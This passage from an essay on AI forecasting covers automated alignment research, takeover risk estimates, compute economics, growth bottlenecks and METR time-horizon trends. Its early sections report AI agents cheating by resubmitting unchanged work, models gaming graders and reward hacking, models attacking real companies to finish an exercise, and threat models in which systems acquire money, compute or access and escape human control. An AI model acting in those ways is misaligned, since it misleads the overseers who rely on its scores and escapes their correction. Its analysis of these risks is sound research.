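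In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and kept improving their scores on several tests. For all ten failures, the best method also improved behavior on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

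The agents' methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures those researchers worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and each of the agents' results was the best of about 150 attempts. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Training on these examples raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training.

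So these failures depend on how a model is trained. A prediction that future models will deceive or flatter has to include a prediction about how companies will train them.

Chen and colleagues' results don't show that companies can train away whatever goes wrong in advanced AI. They worked on failures that people already knew how to measure, and they didn't check whether the improvements survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which seems to cause much of the trouble. Of the 1,601 methods their agents produced, 39 involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting unchanged work in the hope of scoring higher by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much research on making AI safe has no clear test of success, so automated work on it could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving everyone confident without good reason.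 Chen and colleagues' success depended on good tests, so it doesn't extend to problems that lack them.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

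Paul Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If both figures assume the same pace of development, and only such a system could take over, they imply roughly a 30% chance that the system would do so within the year if it existed. This 30% is partly a forecast of behavior, so it needs different evidence from the one-in-three figure, which is a forecast of capability.

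His worry about behavior starts from the licensing fact that companies reward models for high scores, not for actually helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. He expects better graders and fixes for known hacks to help for the next few generations. Beyond that, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. One reason to expect the fixes to stop working is that a grader must be able to tell good work from bad. People can check whether a program runs, but they may not be able to check a thousand-page plan from a system that understands the subject far better than they do. Qi and colleagues and Anthropic both expect reward hacking to become harder to prevent as models advance.

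The best argument against predicting a takeover from this also relies on the licensing fact. Reinforcement learning can act only on behavior that affects a score before the grader assigns it. No model has earned a higher score by seizing power months after its task ended, so the fact gives no reason to expect training to produce such behavior. Observations so far agree with this. The model that Qi and colleagues trained to cheat sought reward only within its task, and Anthropic's models attacked real companies to finish an exercise. Companies also have a strong commercial motive to remove hacks, since customers pay for work rather than scores, and the two companies with the lowest hacking rates seem to have made progress.

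Christiano's side has two good replies. The first is the lesson of the coin example, that training may leave a system with a broader aim than the one the designers scored, and the difference might not appear until the system has options it never had in training. The second is that training can reinforce more kinds of behavior as tasks get longer. If a company grades a system on a month-long project, acquiring money, computing power or access early in the month could raise the score at the end, and training would then reinforce that behavior.

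Both replies describe ways the reassuring evidence could fail to apply to advanced systems, but neither provides evidence that it will fail. A takeover would need systems whose aims outlast their tasks, enough of them acting together, and human defenses too weak to stop them. The July attack is some evidence that agents can act together without permission. There is still no licensing fact for predicting that the other two conditions will hold for systems that nobody has built. The prediction that no takeover will happen also lacks a licensing fact, because Anthropic's reassuring observations come from models that people could still stop.

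The evidence supports predicting that if a company trains a model heavily on tasks with exploitable grading and catches few of the exploits, the model will game graders on new tasks more often than it did before that training. This should also hold for systems somewhat more capable than today's, as long as companies train them in much the same way. An unconditional forecast of reward hacking in 2028 also requires predicting how much companies will spend on finding the exploits.

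To narrow the gap between this comparison and Christiano's conclusion, researchers could repeat Qi and colleagues' experiment with models of several sizes and tasks lasting hours, days and weeks, and look for aims that continue after grading. If such aims appeared and grew stronger with model size or task length, researchers could investigate whether that trend licenses his forecast.

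## Using economic facts

Scaling laws show how much a model's loss would fall with more compute, but not whether anyone will pay for that compute. Physical limits don't show how quickly companies will approach them. Economic facts can support predictions about both, but they tend to hold for only a few years because they depend on what people choose to buy, what sellers charge and what governments allow.

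Norton discusses an extreme case, the prediction of share prices. Chartists look for patterns in past prices that come before a rise or a fall. The economist Burton Malkiel objects that if people know a stock will rise tomorrow, they will buy it today, and the price will rise today instead. Any profitable regularity that traders can discover "is bound to destroy itself", whereas bismuth's melting point doesn't change when chemists publish it.

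Publishing a graph of chip sales doesn't lead buyers to cancel their orders, so the trends behind AI aren't fragile in that way. But they still result from people's decisions, which can change.

### Effective compute

A company that finds an algorithm needing half as much arithmetic for the same result gains about as much as if it had doubled its chips. Effective compute counts both kinds of gain. It is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors:

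1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25.

Each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute as a year earlier, companies spend 2.5 times as many dollars on compute, and better algorithms make each operation as useful as three were a year earlier. Together, these factors multiply effective compute by 11.25 per year. Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10 and warn that the true rate could be much larger or smaller. At 11.25, effective compute would grow about 180,000-fold in five years.

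The hardware factor of 1.5 requires engineers to keep designing chips that deliver more performance per dollar. The research group Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which matches that factor. But it hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The hardware factor also depends on prices. One of Google's own chips delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average purchase, partly because Google pays what the chip costs to procure, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. If Nvidia halved that margin, the hardware factor would jump for a year even if chips didn't improve.

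The algorithm factor requires researchers to keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives estimates of their progress ranging from 2-fold to 6-fold a year. Over five years, those rates compound to 32-fold and 7,776-fold.

The spending factor holds only if companies have the money, or can borrow it, and expect a return. If spending stays at today's level, the product falls to 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year, and growth over five years is about 1,800-fold instead of 180,000-fold. Genewein and colleagues round 4.5 down to 4 and calculate that a computing job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

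So effective compute could grow a lot even if investors lost enthusiasm. But 4.5 may be too high for that case, because the factors aren't independent. Researchers test new algorithms on chips, and a company that stops expanding its budget gives them fewer chips than they would otherwise have had.

### Whether spending can keep growing

The 2.5 figure is an average over a decade. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of spending on AI chips, in 2025 dollars, add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Spending tripled in 2024 but rose only about 63% in 2025. Computing capacity kept growing quickly because the chips bought in 2025 provided 91% more capacity per dollar than those bought in 2024.

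According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This figure already includes the improvement in chips, unlike Genewein and colleagues' similar spending factor. A forecaster who multiplied it by 1.5 to account for better chips would count that improvement twice.

Leading AI companies have expanded faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending has grown 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that these runs would use roughly 3,000 times more compute by 2030 if this continued.

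No company can grow faster than the industry forever. The world's total AI computing capacity grew about 2.6-fold in the latest year. If it kept growing at that rate, a company that started with a tenth of the total and expanded 4-fold a year would own every AI chip in the world after a little more than five years. After that, the company could grow only as fast as chip factories increased the total.

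The source of the money is also changing. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that five technology giants were on course to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. A company with spare cash can keep building even if investors object. Once it has used up that cash, it needs lenders and shareholders who believe in the project, so the facts that license a forecast of its spending then include facts about those lenders and shareholders.

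### The fall in AI shares

Investors' belief weakened in the fall of 2026. On November 5, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% after midterm voters backed limits on data centers (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). An index of chip stocks fell as much as 11.2% that day amid worries about financing, construction delays and the returns on AI spending (Reuters, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*). Chip stocks then lost more than 10% for a second month in a row, which had last happened in 2008 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*).

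Predicting a collapse in AI spending from the fall in share prices takes two inferences, and the one from past share prices to future ones has poor support. Norton describes how schools of investors start from incompatible hypotheses. Fundamental analysts think that a stock's price eventually returns to an underlying value, so a large fall may come before a recovery. Random-walk theorists think that past price changes are almost useless for predicting the next one. Neither hypothesis supports a forecast that prices will keep falling because they have fallen.

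The inference from share prices to spending is better because there is a mechanism: lower prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. Borrowing also got harder for at least one company. Reuters reports that the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached a record high. But demand still gives companies a reason to build. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply.

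Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put around 30% of the US data-center capacity expected to open in 2028 at risk. If worldwide additions in a year were on course to be 2.5 times the previous year's, losing 30% of them would still leave 1.75 times the previous year's, which would be a sharp slowdown but not a stop. By early December it was too soon to know whether companies would cut their chip orders over several quarters, which will be the test of the spending factor.

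### Falling prices

AI is also getting cheaper to use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

The average includes a slowdown. The cost of achieving a score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up. Nils Lehr, one of their readers, pointed out that investors also cover AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may come from a subsidy. Any such part would be lost if investors withdrew, but savings from better algorithms and chips would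 remain.

These prices are for abilities that companies already sell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, but finds that running the best models available has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Advanced AI could therefore be very expensive when it first appears, whatever happens to the price of today's models. Another of Roodman and Bye's readers added that finishing a job, unlike reaching a benchmark score, also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result. The reader expects these costs to fall much more slowly.

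### Bottlenecks

Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, and AI cuts nine of those hours to zero. If each unit still needs an hour of human work, output can rise at most tenfold, even if everyone moves to the remaining task. Making the AI better at the work it already does would not raise that limit.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a model of economic growth in 2017. In their model, the economy combines the results of many tasks, and a number called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At *σ* = 0 the tasks must go together in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. If a fraction *β* of tasks becomes free and unlimited, and workers spread themselves over the rest, output rises by at most a factor of

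(1 − *β*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*))

when *σ* is below 1. When it is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

| Elasticity *σ* | Half the tasks free | 90% free | 99% free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 10,000 | 100 million |

The model also explains how two centuries of automation could leave growth roughly steady. Each year machines take over some of the remaining tasks, which raises the ceiling a little, and the economy grows toward it. Growth speeds up if machines can do everything, because the economy can then add labor by building more machines. If machines also do the research, some versions of the model reach infinite output in a finite time. No real economy could do that, so the equations must stop applying before then, but the model doesn't show when.

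Later models differ mainly in their assumptions about the tasks that remain. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these tasks "weak links" and expect them to hold growth back for a long time. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh show that wages and output depend on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity, because if they do, machines can eventually do them all. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would profitably take over 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their costs by 14.4% on average. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of only 0.66% over the decade. The multiplication is sound, but the 4.6% came from studies of what AI could do at the time, so it can't license a forecast about systems that do far more.

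### How easily tasks replace one another

The ceiling depends so heavily on *σ* that a forecaster needs a good estimate of it. Economists have mostly measured a related quantity, how easily machinery replaces labor. Michael Knoblach and colleagues surveyed studies of this quantity in 2020 and put it between 0.45 and 0.87 for the United States. If those values also applied to tasks, making 90% of tasks free could raise output at most 66-fold at the low end and about 49 million-fold at the high end.

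This evidence supports the claim that bottlenecks exist, because the whole range lies below 1, but it gives almost no support to any particular ceiling. The studies also cover periods when machines became moderately cheaper, and *σ* might change if machine work became nearly free. People might redesign products to avoid the expensive human step, as they did when ready-made clothes replaced tailoring. Or they might find that some steps, such as a judge's decision, have no substitute.

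### AI that speeds up AI research

Most forecasts of explosive growth assume that AI will do AI research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which then find still better algorithms. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

Let *r* be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort grows in proportion to efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency takes

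2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and a thousandfold improvement takes about three years. With *r* at 0.8, each takes 19% longer, and the same improvement takes about twelve.

Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and somewhat more than 1 for image recognition, with wide margins of error. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and his colleagues use a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. These figures come from research by humans on particular programs. To apply them to AI research by AI systems, a forecaster needs a fact of analogy that nobody has yet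 established.

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that an explosion of this kind is unlikely. He points out that ideas get harder to find. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Defenders of the explosion reply that *r* already accounts for this. An 18-fold increase is just over four doublings of effort, and over the same period the number of transistors doubled more than 20 times. That makes *r* about 5, so progress would easily have accelerated if chips had been designing themselves. Progress therefore doesn't have to slow down just because ideas get harder to find. But this doesn't establish that *r* is above 1 for AI software, which is a different technology.

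Thorstad also doubts that greater efficiency brings a proportional increase in intelligence. In chess, each doubling of compute has tended to add a similar number of rating points, so exponential growth in compute gives only steady improvement. Genewein and colleagues accept that AI could work this way, and that progress would then be slow unless effective compute grew faster. But improvement can still be fast if the doublings come quickly. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it takes three years to grow a thousandfold. If automated research achieved the same growth in one year, AI would make three years' progress in that time.

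Thorstad's remaining worry is bottlenecks, and the evidence on them is contradictory. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and compute at four AI companies to estimate how easily researchers can replace chips. One version of their model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, meaning more researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the elasticity was near zero, so a lack of chips would soon hold up extra researchers.

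The choice between these versions depends on whether results from small experiments hold in large models. Sometimes they don't, as when a design that performs worse in small models overtakes its rival in larger ones. AI companies could measure how often this happens by checking which small-scale findings held in their largest models. This would be more useful than further argument about explosions in general.

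*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates how much the supply of chips could matter. It supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much effective compute as a human-level system, and that the world has twice what the human-level system needs. If effective physical capacity then grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year, the missing 50-fold increase takes about 16 years. If capacity grows tenfold each year, it takes less than two years. The paper presents these numbers as assumptions, not estimates, but they show that a forecast about AI self-improvement can depend on how many data centers people agree to build.

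### Measurements so far

Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at what customers would pay for it, has recently doubled about every month. At that pace, use would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so the trend can't last long. The trend also measures research input, not output. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, but heavy use and enthusiasm still don't establish a speedup. Stronger evidence would be algorithms improving each year by well over their past factor of about 3, if extra staff and chips couldn't explain the increase.

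AI's effect on the wider economy is still hard to see. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is close to the average since 1947 and at the low end of the range for the past two years. At this rate, output per hour would double in 33 years. Economists usually use "explosive growth" to mean about 30% a year, which would double output in under three years.

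The figure is evidence against the view that AI has already transformed production. In the fixed-proportions model, making just 2% of all work free within a year would raise output per hour by about 2%, which would leave almost nothing for every other source of growth. The figure is much weaker evidence against explosive growth later. In the same model, automating the first half of all tasks only doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. An economy heading for explosive growth could therefore look ordinary until machines had taken over most of the work. Productivity figures will give little warning, so forecasters should also track which tasks still delay finished work, such as clinical trials or connecting a data center to the grid, and whether AI is starting to do them.

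## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

One of the best-known forecasts about AI extrapolates a trend measured by METR. The length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person, has grown exponentially since 2019. If this trend continues, models will soon complete tasks that take a person a month, and later a year.

### How METR measures a time horizon

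METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI agents, which are models with tools for actions such as running code. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Each agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

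METR fits a curve to each model's results. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of

*h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a *β* of about 0.6. At that value, a 50% horizon of 12 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

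A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are based on how long the work takes people who are new to it, such as a freelancer on the first day of a job. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

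### Three lines from one point

In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates in January 2026, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161. The leading model in the revision, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. A forecaster could extend the trend from there in at least three ways:

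| Data used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

(Rounding 196 days up to seven months gives 17 hours instead of 19.)

Some of the apparent speedup came from the new tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. That made the line steeper, although none of these models had changed.

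*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the two suites using seven systems that METR had tested on both. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). That conversion alone would turn a doubling time of 165 days into 137, which is most of the way to 131. The estimate is rough, but it shows why a forecaster can't extend a trend from one suite using horizons from another.

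### What METR measured in 2026

Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. All three lines had implied a horizon of less than 10 hours by then. But the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result was compatible with all of them.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this was much too low, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. In May METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

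METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. It added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

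If a working week is 40 hours, the longest horizon grew 7.5-fold in just under a year, doubling about every 124 days. The line fitted to data since 2023 therefore predicted the growth well, while the longer trend predicted too little growth and the steepest one too much. This is only a rough test, because METR changed its tasks again and "about a week" is a round number.

### Compute as the licensing fact

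METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and because METR saw no slowdown that would justify an S-shaped curve. These reasons support using an exponential to describe past growth, but a forecaster needs a fact about what makes time horizons grow in order to extend it.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, propose that the cause is growth in compute. Let *Y* be the time horizon, *C* the training compute, and *A* a multiplier for better algorithms, so that *AC* is effective compute. They assume that *Y* depends only on *AC*, and that algorithms improve according to

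d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *b*) *E*^*λ*.

Here *E* is the compute that companies spend on experiments, and a positive *b* means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. If *E* grows steadily, *A* eventually grows at *λ*/*b* times the rate of *E*. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute. Then

growth rate of *Y* = *γ*(1 + *λ*/*b*) × growth rate of compute,

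where *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. That implies a constant *γ*, so the growth rate of horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If the growth rate of compute halved, horizons would double every 392 days instead of every 196.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. The second delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

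The equation for *A* includes compute but no researchers, so it rules out runaway software progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and intend their model to apply only until such progress starts. Newsroom America reports that a METR study from November 2026 suggests AI may already have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, the omission of researchers is becoming serious.

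In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers and get the same result, provided that growth in the number of researchers slows along with growth in compute. This assumption is reasonable for people, since the same budget pays for researchers and compute. It is less reasonable for AI systems that do research, because better software makes them cheaper to run.

The assumption of steady past growth has also weakened. Whitfill and colleagues used the seven-month trend. If horizon growth really sped up after 2023 and compute growth did not, the two weren't proportional even before any slowdown.

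Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their theory on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. It roughly did, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, though less after correcting for models whose size and training data were out of balance. In addition, most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

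Outsiders can't easily do better, because the data needed to check this licensing fact aren't public. The people best placed to check it work at the AI companies. Costa examined 62 AI systems and found both a training-compute estimate and a METR horizon for only seven. Among the 2026 models in his sample, companies had kept the training compute of every closed model secret, and METR had measured none of the open ones.

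### Reinforcement learning and the faster line

Growth in total compute doesn't explain why horizons would have started doubling faster. A likely cause is that companies moved compute into reinforcement learning, which trains models directly on tasks like METR's. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January revision, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of spending. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can multiply that share by ten only twice, after which compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total compute.

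The reported doubling time of 3.6 months doesn't show this slowdown yet. But the proposed cause has some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works well. It found no similar speedup on a test in which models can't use outside tools, a setup that recent training hasn't focused on, although the data for that test were limited.

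Background facts plausibly license extrapolating the 131-day doubling time, but only for work with checkable results, and those facts may stop holding within a year or two.

### Errors that mostly change the values

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. No task was longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, its fitted curve reaches 50% near or beyond the end of the data, so the horizon is itself an extrapolation. Better measurements are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

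In a research note in March 2026, METR's Alexander Barry tried other reasonable ways to analyze the same results. He showed that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though better performance should not lower the estimate. This happens because METR's curve allows almost no failures on very easy tasks. A few such failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length.

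Fitting other curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mostly because it did unusually well on a handful of them. Barry also found that 80% of the estimated task lengths were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates on a list are likely to be too high, and correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%.

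These errors matter a great deal for judging what Opus 4.6 could do, but much less for the trend. Its 12 hours is about 7.7 doublings above early GPT-4's 3.5 minutes. Cutting the 12 hours by 30% removes half a doubling, which lengthens the average doubling time by about 7%.

A later reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar result after allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A possible bias remains untested: if METR gave the harder tasks to its more skilled people, those tasks will look shorter than they would be for a typical expert, and true growth will have been faster than the chart shows.

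All these checks use METR's own tasks, so they can't reveal a fault that affects the whole suite. In Costa's audit, 52 of the quantitative results (73%) came from METR's program. These results are useful, but they aren't independent confirmations.

### Doubts about the trend itself

Extending the line also requires that the time a task takes humans keep tracking how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked this with METR's data on 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

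Nguyen and Fithian accept that horizons have grown exponentially, and their new estimates mainly affect models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. But they see no reason why longer tasks must follow the pattern of shorter ones. If task difficulty barely increased between 100 and 1,000 hours, horizons would rise rapidly without much improvement in the models, whereas a steep increase in difficulty could make horizons stall even as the models kept improving.

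They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. The chart's line may therefore be straight because ability at METR's tasks grew steadily, with the hours serving as a convenient label. A forecaster who believes that ability will keep growing still needs evidence about how it converts into hours beyond the tested range.

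Gregory Lewis's *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) goes further, arguing that benchmarks may show only which of two models is better, not by how much. If so, there is no fact about how fast capability is growing. The objection succeeds against the claim that the chart shows AI getting twice as capable every few months. It is weaker against a forecast stated in hours, because eight hours of an expert's work is twice as much as four.

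Long tasks may also differ in kind from short ones. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. A test with a hundred 30-second questions is better seen as a hundred short tasks than as one 50-minute task. If most large projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an AI system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size, and "time horizon" would stop meaning much. Cotra doubts that splitting up projects will fully work, because doing it well can itself take months of thought.

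The trend has much less support outside the kind of task METR uses. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about real work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap of 33 times would not change the growth rate, and real work would lag by about five doublings, or less than two years at 131 days per doubling. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implies. Four months is a short period, and he compared the companies' figures with a reconstruction instead of METR's own measurements, but if the slower growth persists, real work has a different trend from METR's tasks.

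METR's November tests of judgment suggest a similar limit. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at evaluation design, where METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" and rated models "clearly below" it a year ago. Two ratings are too few to establish a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

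### The forecast restated

The claim that AI will soon do month-long jobs combines what METR measures with much that it doesn't. A forecaster who writes out the evidence, the licensing fact and the domain where that fact holds could defend the narrower claim that, by the end of November 2027, at least one publicly available model will have a 50% time horizon above 100 hours on METR's November 2026 tasks.

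The evidence is a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026 and the record of growth before it. The licensing fact is that compute for training on automatically checked tasks will keep growing at half its recent rate or faster, and that horizons on such tasks will keep rising with it in about the same proportion as before. At half the post-2023 rate, the horizon would double every 262 days and grow from 40 hours to 105 in a year, which leaves the forecast little margin. If horizon growth instead fell to half its older rate of one doubling every 196 days, the horizon would reach only 76 hours.

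The domain is well-specified software work that a program can grade. A model with a 100-hour horizon in this domain would not necessarily be able to replace an employee for two and a half weeks, because much of an employee's work depends on judgment and on knowing the organization. Advanced AI would be a further step beyond replacing an employee.

Even if the licensing fact is true, the prediction could fail because companies keep their best models private, or because METR has too few long tasks to measure a horizon above 100 hours.

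If a new model were trained with several times its predecessor's compute and its horizon were no longer, that would be strong evidence against the licensing fact. Several quarters of falling chip orders would be an earlier warning, as would smaller gains from each increase in reinforcement learning. The forecaster should also check whether models do as well on METR's 200-hour tasks as on its 50-hour ones. If they do, the time a task takes a human no longer tracks its difficulty at those lengths, and a jump in the horizon would be weak evidence of progress. If METR changes its tasks again, she should retest the old models on the new tasks before comparing them with newer models.

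## Judging forecasters' probabilities and rival methods

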